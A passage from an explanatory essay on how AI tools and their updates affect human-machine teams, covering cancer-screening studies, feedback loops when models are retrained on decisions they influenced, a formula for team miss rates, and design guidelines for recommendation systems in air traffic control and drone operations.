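Patients with laboratory results now tended to score higher and displaced untested patients from the list, although nothing about the untested patients had changed. A clinician who relied on the list to find sick patients early would have no obvious reason to suspect this. The overall compatibility score could also hide it, so Siddappa and colleagues calculated compatibility separately for patients with and without the new data. They used a version of the score for rankings, which measures how many of the patient pairs that the old model ordered correctly are still ordered correctly by the new one. Since no clinicians used these lists, the study cannot show how many of the missing patients they would have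 found anyway.

### Whether people notice

People tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected the moves of an AI agent in a simple grid game. They were then offered an updated agent, which most could accept or reject after watching both versions play. The researchers had told them explicitly that updates could make the agent worse. When an update was worse across a range of boards, participants who watched both versions on the board they had just corrected made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

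People sometimes have little sign that an update has changed anything important. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Mistral's chatbot every day for a month. The average score it gave presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50 when Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new version of the service, and stayed there. To a user, the update looked mainly like a renamed option.

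Even people who notice that a machine has changed may continue to rely on it as before. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes users whose stated beliefs about an AI stay fixed from users whose beliefs change but whose reliance on it does not. Asking staff whether they trust a new version is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often they catch its errors.

Later evidence partly supports Bansal's finding. There is good evidence that updates to recent systems still introduce new errors while improving average performance. The evidence that teams then perform worse is weaker and comes mostly from games played by online workers. The effect seems likely to extend to professionals who check only some of the machine's output, but how much it matters in a hospital or factory is still uncertain.

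### When a machine learns from decisions it influenced

Influence also runs the other way, because makers often retrain machines on records of human decisions. If the machine influenced those decisions, its errors can return as training data. With the detection tool, this could happen as follows:

1. Version 1 fails to mark a faint type of cancer.
2. A radiologist who has come to trust unmarked areas reports the scan as clear.
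3. The hospital records the scan as clear, and the maker adds it to the training data.
4. After retraining, version 2 gives similar scans an even lower risk score.
5. Radiologists see fewer marks on such scans and have less reason to examine them closely.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop because the training data depend on decisions people made using earlier predictions. A later cancer diagnosis can break the loop if the maker waits for it and corrects the old record.

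In an outcome feedback loop, a decision based on the model's prediction changes what happens to the patient, so waiting for the outcome does not help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model for deciding who should receive ECMO, which uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors withhold ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies, as do others like them. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save them, but nobody would find out because they no longer receive it.

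Errors can accumulate quickly when the predicted event is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients would die whatever the model predicted, and the model wrongly predicts death for 1% of the other 9,900. If doctors withdrew treatment from those 99 patients and they all died, the records would show 199 deaths, about half of them caused by the model's errors. The retrained model would look accurate on these records because the wrongly predicted deaths would appear in them as actual deaths.

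*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a loop using intensive-care records and yearly updates. In the worst case, every false prediction of death became a recorded death. An alarm threshold set only to maximise a standard accuracy measure gave a false positive rate of 19%, and the model deteriorated more over the years than one with a threshold that gave 9%. A silent trial, in which clinicians never see the model's predictions, cannot reveal this problem because the predictions don't affect anybody's care.

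Real clinicians do not follow every prediction. When Adam and colleagues assumed that half of the errors had no effect on the records, the model deteriorated less than one that made half as many errors but had all of them recorded as true. So people who independently check a machine's predictions protect its future training data as well as current patients. If they become complacent, more of its errors enter the records, and the next version may be worse when they are checking it least.

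A model can also appear less accurate because it works. If a warning system predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and doctors intervene and keep the patient well, the record looks like a false alarm. Retraining on many such records could lower the predicted risk for the kinds of patients the warnings had helped.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, tried to estimate this effect for CHARTwatch, a system that has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The team then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions informed by these observations. Each simulated retraining reduced performance by less than 2% on a standard measure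 of how well the model ranks patients by risk, but the losses added up over time. This suggests that the feedback loop is slow, at least where clinicians often disagree with the machine. The losses come from simulation, though, and a system whose users follow it more often could deteriorate faster.

A simulation study described in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* found that in hospitals with several models, a model that changes care can also affect the data the other models learn from. Similar loops can occur outside medicine. Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of the property website Zillow, whose price estimates appeared to amplify errors in house prices, and a mathematical result about policing. If a city sends police only in proportion to the crime they discover, it eventually sends all of them to the area where crime was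 slightly higher at the start.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a deployed model is helping. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays good. It also shows that when a model becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, this may be a sign of benefit. A hospital that withdrew its warning system because of such a decline could be removing a system that was helping patients.

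### Cleaner training data

The simplest way to weaken a feedback loop is to leave records the machine may have affected out of its training data. Colacci and colleagues tested this by removing patients who had triggered an alert but had not deteriorated, and concluded that it may help. But this also removes patients who would not have deteriorated even without the alert, and the model needs these false alarms to learn when not to raise an alert.

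Another option is to withhold the machine's predictions from some cases to see what happens without them. This gives much better evidence, but it may be unethical if the machine helps people. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a cheaper method for medical imaging, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with the AI's predictions. Human experts then examine the disagreements. These checks are independent only if radiologists reach their own conclusions before seeing the AI's marks. Otherwise, their reports may repeat its mistakes.

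Makers can also keep a fixed set of trustworthy cases that they never use for training. This would reveal some kinds of deterioration with little effort, but the set becomes less representative as patients and treatments change. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict what would happen under a specified treatment, which avoids confusing "will die" with "will die if we withhold ECMO". These models need good data, ideally from randomised trials, or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

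### Reducing the disruption of an update

Compatible training is attractive because users don't have to do anything. Microsoft reported that engineers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but lost more accuracy as they sought more compatibility. A high compatibility score doesn't mean the update is better, since a new version that copied the old one would score 1 and correct nothing. Only the maker can train the model, so a hospital that buys the tool has to ask for compatibility before it signs the contract. The training penalty may also target the wrong problem. Siddappa and colleagues found that methods for preserving the order of untested patients helped only a little, but that setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results restored most or all of the lost detections with almost no downside.

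Release notes take the maker little effort but take up every reader's attention. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that disclosing every change would overload users, while disclosing none would leave them relying on outdated knowledge. They propose telling each group of users only about changes large enough to affect how they should use the system. This seems right, though somebody still has to set the threshold, and a clinician will not read even a good note during an emergency. A notice that the system has changed, with no further detail, could do harm. Solomon and colleagues cite research in which such notices helped repair users' trust after failures, but that trust would be misplaced if the update had not fixed the problem.

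Showing people examples works better, at least in a game. When Solomon and colleagues showed participants the two agents on a board where their results differed most, the share who correctly judged a harmful update rose from 42.0% to 72.7%. Finding such examples requires cases with known answers, and the participants were not experts.

Examples also matter when an employer retrains its staff. For the tool with 60 new errors per 1,000 cases, a practice session of 100 random cases would contain only about six. A trainer who selected cases from the 60 could teach the new weaknesses much faster, but should mix in correct outputs so that people don't become too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that training will be easier if the errors follow a simple pattern, because participants did better when Marvin's errors depended on one combination of features instead of two. But training takes staff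 away from work, and it would be hard to keep up with monthly updates.

With a staged rollout, an employer gives the update to some wards or sites first. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend choosing them at random where possible, so that the others provide a fair comparison. Smaller problems take more patients to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed cancers from 8% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need about 3,200 cancers in each group. Finding a fall in detection from 18.8% to 4.2%, like the one in the emergency department study, would take only about 70 admitted patients without laboratory results in each group, provided that someone analysed those patients separately. Both numbers would be higher in practice because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results.

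A staged rollout also leaves two versions in use, which could confuse staff who move between wards. If the maker changes several things at once, it may be impossible to tell which change caused a problem. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a large release that may have fixed old failures in an AI agent while introducing a new one, but a recording defect could also explain the scores. Problems are easier to trace in smaller releases, though users then have more updates to get used to.

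Rolling back to the old version limits the damage if an update goes wrong. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about model releases, recommends keeping established models available during transitions where possible. This requires the maker to maintain two versions. Sheng and Lu tried a partial rollback, sending the 10% of cases that seemed most likely to have gone wrong back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in only one of three tests, of 1.8 percentage points, because the old model got some answers wrong that the new one had right.

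Rollback works best soon after the update, before people have adapted to the new version. In the example of the 1,000 cases, rolling back has a compatibility score of 740/850, or about 0.87, compared with 0.925 for the original update. Users who had learned to trust the new version would meet 110 new errors, whereas the original update introduced 60. Any records the new version had influenced would also stay in the training data unless somebody removed them.

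## Calculating the risk of the team instead of the machine

A hospital that uses a tool to mark possible cancers on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) may have to decide whether to keep an update or roll it back. It needs to know which version would lead to fewer missed cancers. The tool's own miss rate isn't enough to tell, because a cancer the tool fails to mark harms the patient only if the radiologist also fails to call her back. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses such a tool as its example to show how to calculate the combined risk of tool and radiologist.

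The calculation applies to a demand, which is one occasion when the team must act correctly. Here a demand is one woman's set of mammograms. Strigini and colleagues consider only women who have cancer, so the team fails if it does not recall the woman for further tests. The same equations would work for false alarms. These also matter, because a team could avoid every miss by recalling everybody.

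### Why multiplying the two miss rates misleads

A radiologist and a tool tend to miss cancers in the same patients, because a faint cancer in dense tissue is hard for both to find. If each misses 25% of cancers and they fail independently, about 6% of cancers will get past both. Because their failures overlap, the real figure is probably higher.

*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) used data from a UK trial to measure how often readers, the specialists who interpret mammograms, missed the same cancers as a detection tool. Fifty readers had examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, both with and without the tool, R2 ImageChecker. Without it, readers missed 24.7% of the cancers, and the tool failed to mark 25%. If these failures were independent, both would occur in 6.2% of readings of the cancer cases, but the unaided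 reader and the tool both failed in 14.3%. Unaided readers missed 57% of the cancers that the tool also missed, but only 14% of those it marked correctly.

A team would miss as few as 14.3% of cancers only if readers recalled every cancer the tool marked correctly and otherwise decided as they did without it. With the tool, readers missed 24.2%, hardly fewer than before. They dismissed some correct marks, which is understandable because the tool also made many false ones. They also missed some cancers they had recalled without it.

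### A formula for the team

Strigini and colleagues first considered a model in which the reader and the tool search separately, and the reader then judges everything that either has found. They rejected it because readers may not search and judge in separate steps, and may judge a spot differently after seeing whether the tool marked it. Their alternative uses only how often the reader fails after the tool has succeeded, and how often after it has failed:

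P(team fails) = Σ p(x) × [P(human fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(human fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails)]

Here x is a type of case, p(x) is the share of cases of that type, and Σ sums the results for all types. The upright bar means "given that", and every probability in the brackets is for type x. Each type should be narrow enough that its cases are about equally difficult.

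Strigini and colleagues invented these numbers to show how the formula works, though they considered the orders of magnitude realistic:

| Type of cancer | Share in the clinic | Tool misses | Reader misses when the tool fails | Reader misses when the tool succeeds | Team misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.143 |
| Difficult | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.605 |

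For easy cancers, the team's miss rate is 0.14 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.07 = 0.143. Across the clinic it is 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same readers and tool would have a miss rate of 0.235. Researchers can correct for the different mix of cancers if they know the miss rate for each type, but not from the trial's overall figure alone.

The importance index, t(x), is the difference that the tool's failure makes to the reader's miss rate:

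t(x) = P(human fails | machine fails) − P(human fails | machine succeeds)

It is 0.04 for easy cancers and 0.50 for difficult ones. The formula then becomes:

P(team fails) = Σ p(x) × [P(human fails | machine succeeds) + P(machine fails) × t(x)]

A better tool can reduce only the second term in the brackets. Even with a perfect tool, the first term would remain, and the team would miss 14% of easy cancers unless the readers changed.

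Averages are not enough to calculate that second term. In the clinic, the averages are 10.4% for the tool's miss rate, 0.086 for t(x), and 16.6% for the readers' miss rate when the tool succeeds. Combining these gives a team miss rate of 0.166 + 0.104 × 0.086 = 0.175, but the correct figure is 0.189. The remaining 0.014 is the covariance, which measures how the tool's miss rate and t(x) vary together across types of case. It is positive because the tool fails most often on the cancers where its failure matters most. If another tool had the same average miss rate but failed only on easy cancers, the covariance would be negative and the team would miss 17.0% of cancers.

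t(x) can be high even if the tool does not influence the reader. In the UK trial, readers using the tool missed 59.4% of the cancers that it had missed and 12.4% of those it had marked correctly, a gap of 47 percentage points. The gap was 43 points when they worked without the tool, so nearly all of it came from some cancers being harder to detect than others. Strigini and colleagues therefore suggest that "coherence index" may be a better name, since t(x) measures how closely the reader's results follow the tool's, whatever the reason.

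### How much a better machine helps

If engineers cut the tool's miss rate on easy cancers from 0.07 to 0.007, the team's miss rate on these cancers falls only from 0.143 to 0.140, because readers did almost as well when the tool failed as when it succeeded. A tenfold reduction in the tool's miss rate on difficult cancers cuts the team's miss rate on them from 0.605 to 0.421. Across the clinic, the improvement on easy cancers lowers the team's overall miss rate from 0.189 to 0.187, while the improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 0.171, even though difficult cancers are only a tenth of the total.

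These results assume that readers go on behaving as before. Strigini and colleagues warn that they may not, but do not calculate how much adaptation would cancel the gain. Their numbers make this easy to work out. For easy cancers, the gain disappears if readers' misses after the tool fails rise from 0.18 to 0.54:

0.14 × 0.993 + 0.54 × 0.007 = 0.143

It also disappears if their misses after the tool succeeds rise from 0.14 to about 0.1425:

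0.1425 × 0.993 + 0.18 × 0.007 = 0.143

A rise to 0.54 is plausible because the improved tool would fail on only seven easy cancers in every 1,000, so readers would get little practice at catching its failures. Slightly more haste, or slightly less patience with false marks, could cause the rise to 0.1425, which is only about one extra miss for every 400 cancers that the tool marks correctly.

The gain on difficult cancers is much harder to lose. Even if readers missed every difficult cancer that the improved tool missed, the team's miss rate on difficult cancers would be 0.425, well below 0.605. Readers' miss rate on the difficult cancers the tool marked correctly would have to rise from 0.40 to 0.59 to cancel the improvement. But readers don't know which cancers are difficult, so if they became less careful in general, their reading of easy ones would suffer too. If their miss rate on correctly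 marked easy cancers rose from 0.14 to about 0.162, the clinic's overall miss rate would return to 0.189.

### Missing and misplaced marks

The UK trial included few cancers that the tool had missed, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues ran an experiment with more of them, reported in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). Twenty readers from the trial used the tool to examine 60 new cases. Thirty were cancers, and the tool had missed 20 of these, either marking only the wrong places or marking nothing. The researchers did not warn the readers that the tool would perform so badly.

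The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cancers were very hard to see, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers, who worked without the tool. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Of the remaining 24, the readers with the tool recalled 61% and those without it recalled 73%.

| What the tool did with the cancer | Recalled with the tool | Recalled without the tool |
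|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 55% | 67% |
| Marked nothing | 33% | 54% |

The gap was widest for cancers on scans with no marks, which suggests that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. This habit also has benefits, since readers falsely recalled 6% of healthy women with unmarked scans when they had the tool, compared with 12% without it. Most unmarked scans in real screening are normal, so the reassurance would usually be justified, but not for the few women whose cancers the tool had not marked.

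The experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with the tool also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, though that difference was not statistically significant. Those readers may have been stricter about recalling anyone. They had also learned to use the tool on cases where it missed a much smaller share of cancers. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to ordinary screening, but a useful example of what can happen when people keep using a machine in the same way after it has become less reliable. Ten of these readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

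*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a similar effect in a more recent experiment, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without it and 39% with it. This study was also small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, so it is better evidence that missing marks can mislead readers than of how often they do in practice.

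Complacency is only one possible explanation. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that a screening programme can recall only a limited number of women. If the tool's marks lead to more recalls, readers may compensate by requiring stronger evidence before recalling a woman whose scan has no marks. They could do this even if they checked every scan carefully and distrusted the tool. The team might then miss fewer cancers overall, but some of the risk would move from women whose cancers the tool marks to women whose cancers it does not.

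### Which readers the tool helps

The tool made almost no difference to the average result in the UK trial, but that average combined gains and losses. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) ranked the 50 readers by the share of cancers they recalled without the tool minus the share of healthy women they recalled. For the 44 lower-ranked readers, using the tool raised the share of easy cancers recalled by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six highest-ranked readers, it lowered the share of difficult cancers recalled by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

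Without the tool, the best readers recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the others recalled 29%, so the best readers had more correct recalls to lose. A missing mark can lead a reader who has noticed a cancer but is unsure about it not to recall it. This can't happen with a cancer the reader hasn't noticed.

The loss is worrying but uncertain. It comes from only about 90 pairs of decisions, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. The six readers may also have ranked highest partly by chance. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because a reader's rank was only weakly related to the share of cancers recalled.

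Wrong advice can mislead inexperienced readers more than experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This does not necessarily conflict with the result for the six best readers, because experience is different from accuracy. A wrong rating also gives a reader a specific answer to copy, whereas a missing mark mainly affects readers who have already noticed something.

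The human miss rates in Strigini and colleagues' formula should vary by reader as well as by type of case. A tool that improves results at an average clinic could worsen them at a clinic with unusually good readers.

### The Swedish screening trial

US regulators approved R2 ImageChecker in 1998. The best evidence on a modern tool comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026.

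In the AI-supported team described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10, which made up about 7% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the scan themselves.

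The AI-supported team detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, and AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI support may not have reduced interval cancers, but it is unlikely to have increased them by 20% or more, the trial's preset limit.

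This is strong evidence that one radiologist with this AI, plus a second for the riskiest scans, can do better than two radiologists without it. The trial measured the whole team, so its result includes any harm from missing or false marks. The radiologists kept using their own judgement. They had instructions to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1.2% of scans, unless the AI's finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of those women.

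Other arrangements have produced smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, compares the Swedish trial's 29% rise in cancers detected at screening with the results of two other prospective studies. Detection rose by 4% when AI replaced one of two radiologists, and by 13.8% when single readers in Korea used AI. The meta-analysis includes a pooled figure of 13% but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions. The studies also tested different teams, so a hospital should look for the one closest to its own arrangement.

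The Swedish trial is much weaker evidence about long-term adaptation. Screening lasted 20 months, and the radiologists used the same version of the AI throughout. The two years of follow-up tracked the women's health, not later changes in how the radiologists read scans. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group. They spent about half their sessions without AI, which may have helped them keep their skills. If using AI had made them worse at unaided reading, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists, the standard group's results would have suffered and the AI would have looked better than it was. There is no good evidence that this happened, but it cannot be ruled out with this design.

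The radiologists may have become better at using the AI. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women found a 20% increase in cancers detected, compared with 29% for the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to reading with AI and perhaps came to trust it more. The final counts and the interim rates in *Augmentation or erosion?* together imply that screening found about 94 cancers with AI and 58 without it among the last quarter of the women. The ratio would then have risen from about 1.2 to 1.6, but chance could explain the rise because there were so few cancers.

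According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening. If their radiologists seldom read without AI, they will work under conditions that the trial did not test.

### When the reader's miss rates move

Strigini and colleagues themselves raise an objection to all the calculations based on the formula. A better tool may make readers less attentive, so improving the tool can change the numbers that engineers used to predict the benefit. Some people might conclude that such models are useless and that only large, realistic trials can show whether a team is safe.

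Strigini and colleagues reply that such trials may be infeasible, and that a model lets analysts use what they already know about how people adapt. The Swedish trial supports the first point. It began in April 2021, tested one version of one tool, and didn't produce its main result until January 2026. A maker that released an update every year would be several versions ahead by then.

They also argue that readers may not see enough of the tool's failures to notice that it has improved. This seems right for missed cancers. At the cancer rate in the Swedish trial's standard group, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year would see about 34 women with cancer. With the invented miss rates, the tool would miss three or four of these cancers before it improved on easy cases and one or two afterward, a difference no radiologist could reliably notice from a year's work.

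But readers can change their habits for other reasons. They can see within days that a new version makes fewer false marks, and they may hear from the maker that it is more accurate. The readers who found the tool more useful in the 2004 experiment judged it by its distracting marks, although it missed far more cancers. It would be unsafe to assume that readers' miss rates stay the same just because missed cancers are rare.

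The formula is still useful if analysts try a range of values for the reader's miss rate instead of a single one. Suppose that, after the improvement on easy cancers, readers miss between 0.13 and 0.16 of those that the tool marks correctly. The team's miss rate on easy cancers would then be between 0.130 and 0.160. That range is about 12 times as large as the gain from the better tool, so a safety case should not rely on the gain. One hospital sees far too few cancers to detect a rise from 0.14 to 0.1425. The gain on difficult cancers is large enough to remain even if readers adapt considerably, provided that they stay careful with the easy ones. To reduce misses on easy cancers by much, engineers would have to change how readers work with the tool, for example by changing when the marks appear.

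## Guidelines for how the machine should make recommendations

Engineers who design a machine's advice decide whether and when to give it, how many options to offer, how to show confidence and reasons, and how people can reject it. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) collects requirements for these choices from earlier research. McDermott and colleagues wrote it for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government.

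The guide groups its requirements under ten themes. Observability and predictability mean people can see what the machine is doing and predict what it will do next. Directing attention covers alerts, and exploring the solution space covers generating and comparing options. Adaptability is the ability to handle unexpected situations, and directability is people's ability to redirect or stop the machine. Calibrated trust means relying on the machine only as far as its performance justifies, and common ground means sharing goals and assumptions. The remaining themes are clear presentation of information and a design process that involves users.

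The requirements are deliberately general, and some contradict each other because they suit different systems. McDermott and colleagues expect engineers to choose and adapt them after interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role.

### One recommendation on a runway

*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype called the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which recommends the order in which aircraft should use an airport's only runway. In one example, a KLM flight is due to take off before a British Airways flight lands. The British Airways flight speeds up, which leaves too little time for the take-off, so the assistant recommends that the British Airways flight land first. The new order appears as numbers on the controller's screen.

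The assistant should recommend an order only if it has the information to support one. Unannounced training flights appear on the radar but not in the sequence until a controller adds them by hand, and an order that omits an aircraft could be worse than none. McDermott and colleagues require a machine to tell users what it left out of a recommendation, such as the effect of wind on a flight path. An unchanged order can also mislead controllers, much as unmarked scans reassured the mammogram readers. Kirwan and colleagues found that the old order would stay on the screen if the connection failed, so controllers need to see whether the connection is working.

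The guide requires the machine to direct people's attention to changes of plan, malfunctions, broken constraints and events that threaten the team's goals. Alerts should come early enough for people to intervene effectively, but shouldn't interrupt them needlessly. In one of the guide's examples, an assistant immediately points out a missed step in a life-critical process, but holds back new sensor information for two minutes until the process is complete. Similarly, the machine should alert people to the new runway order immediately if the KLM flight is about to enter the runway, but could wait a little if both flights are ten minutes away.

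According to the guide, the machine should offer several solutions that differ in practice, and produce them quickly enough for people to explore and compare them. People should also be able to propose their own solutions, add information the machine lacked, fix parts of the plan and ask "what if" questions. The controller might compare delaying the KLM flight with asking the British Airways flight to slow down. Comparing options is useful when the controller has some minutes to decide, but a controller with only seconds to act is probably better off with one clear recommendation.

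The reliability requirements cover ongoing feedback on how reliable the machine is, what affects its reliability, and how it has performed in specific situations. The guide gives the example of a targeting system that is 98% accurate in dry weather and 93% accurate in rain. Errors are three and a half times as common in rain, but the accuracy figures make the difference look small, so it may be better to show error rates. The machine should also explain its errors, so that people don't stop using it after a few.

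To prevent over-reliance and under-reliance, McDermott and colleagues require the machine to raise few false alarms and to provide information about its purpose, its past performance, how it reached a recommendation and what it assumed. In the runway example, the assistant reports on request that the take-off window is now too short, and the controller can check this against the radar.

The guide requires that the operator be able to stop or redirect the machine, take partial or full manual control, and exceed normal operating limits when necessary. But it also asks designers to consider giving the machine final authority over some time-critical decisions. One example is a system that pulls an aircraft up at the last possible moment to avoid hitting the ground, when waiting for a pilot's approval could be fatal. The controller has more time, so she should keep final authority. If she rejects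 the new order, the assistant must plan around her choice instead of recommending the same order again.

She could also accept a runway order that is already out of date. Cleland-Huang and colleagues warn that a snapshot of a moving system can become stale within seconds, and their drone interface disables buttons for actions that are no longer possible. The button for accepting a runway order should likewise be disabled once that order is out of date.

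After each recommendation, the airport needs to record the software version, the recommendation, the alternatives and reasons shown on the screen, the controller's response and what happened next. The record should distinguish a rejection from a failure to respond, and disagreement with the advice from a practical obstacle, such as a pilot who could not comply. Without these distinctions, an assistant later retrained on the records could learn to avoid good recommendations. Once traffic is quieter, controllers could choose from a short list of reasons for not following the advice.

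### Ranking alerts and explaining actions

A rescue operator with several drones may receive more alerts than anyone can read. Cleland-Huang and colleagues' system, Drone Response, always shows essential alerts. The others have priorities from 1 to 5 and appear only if the number on the screen stays within a set limit. Users set the initial priorities, and both people and the machine can change them during a mission.

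A limit on alerts seems sensible, but an operator could take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. The screen could show how many alerts it has hidden and let the operator open them quickly. Letting the machine change the priorities is riskier. If it lowered the rank of alerts that operators tend to ignore, it could hide the warnings that a complacent operator most needs. A safer rule would let the machine raise priorities but require a person's approval to lower them.

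Drone Response also explains its actions using fixed templates. A drone reports an event, how it responded and why. In mist, for example, it might report that it has descended 8 metres because of limited visibility. The templates distinguish events in the surroundings from events inside the drone, and changes the drone makes itself from changes it needs a person to make.

Fixed templates let operators learn where to look and let engineers check each statement against the drone's data. They also leave little room for persuasive wording. But an explanation that follows a template can be accurate even when the decision is bad. The evidence for both features is also limited, because Cleland-Huang and colleagues have demonstrated them only on their own system.

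### Making two requirements testable

The guide's requirement that alerts leave enough time to intervene is too vague to fail. Suppose simulator sessions show that controllers need up to 10 seconds to notice a new runway order, 15 to decide and 20 to instruct the pilot and hear the reply. That makes 45 seconds, or 60 with a margin. A testable version would be:

*In at least 95% of order changes, the controller notices the change within 10 seconds and still has at least 50 seconds to act.*

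If 59 independent simulated changes all meet this condition, the airport can be 95% confident that the requirement holds, because a system that met the condition only 95% of the time would have about a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing every test. If one change fails, the airport needs 93 tests in total for the same confidence.

The requirement to prevent over-reliance and under-reliance needs two limits, since a controller who rejected everything would never be over-reliant. Suppose the assistant recommends an unsafe order in 2% of cases and the safety case allows only 0.4% to get through. Controllers must then catch 80% of the unsafe orders, because 2% × 20% = 0.4%. The testable version might be:

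*Controllers reject at least 80% of unsafe recommendations and accept at least 95% of sound ones.*

To show with 95% confidence that they reject at least 80% of unsafe recommendations, controllers would have to reject at least 87 of 100 seeded ones. A group whose true rejection rate was 90% would pass about 88% of the time. These thresholds are illustrations, and a real airport should derive them from its own safety case.

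### Reviewing a design before people use it

Kirwan and colleagues developed their assurance method in HAIKU, a European research project on AI in aviation. A human-factors specialist, the design's owner, an AI developer and people who would use the system go through 160 questions in nine areas. They mark each question as satisfied, requiring a design change, too early to judge, or irrelevant. They also draw a diagram of what the person and the AI each do over time, then ask what happens if a step goes wrong.

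By 2024, the project had applied the method to two designs, the runway assistant and a cockpit assistant. The method led to design changes that the developers and users welcomed. The review of the runway assistant showed that incoming controllers need to be briefed on the current sequence when they take over in the middle of a change. Each analysis typically takes one to five days, which is short enough to repeat after a major update.

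The method is good at finding questions that designers have missed, but a team can be too generous in answering them. The team answered "yes" when asked whether the display makes clear that a problem has been resolved, although it noted that some participants in the first trial had missed the arrows that mark a new order. A numerical limit would have made it harder to answer "yes". The project has not yet shown that systems reviewed this way cause fewer errors in use.

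More recent guidelines deal with decisions under time pressure. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, recommend that teams:

- forecast problems and shortages early;
- shift tasks between people and machines as workload changes;
- rehearse prepared routines;
- adjust how much information people receive;
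- build checks on trust into the work;
- monitor performance, cooperation and people's condition throughout.

These guidelines come from published research and two workshops, the second with 21 experts. Neerincx and colleagues did not test them on a working team. Most seem sensible, but the guideline that a machine should prompt people to question its output is harder to follow than it looks. The prompts are meant especially for work under time pressure, when people tend to narrow their attention and stick to their first choice, but they also take time. In urgent work, it may be better to practise such questioning beforehand.

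### Whether explanations help people catch errors

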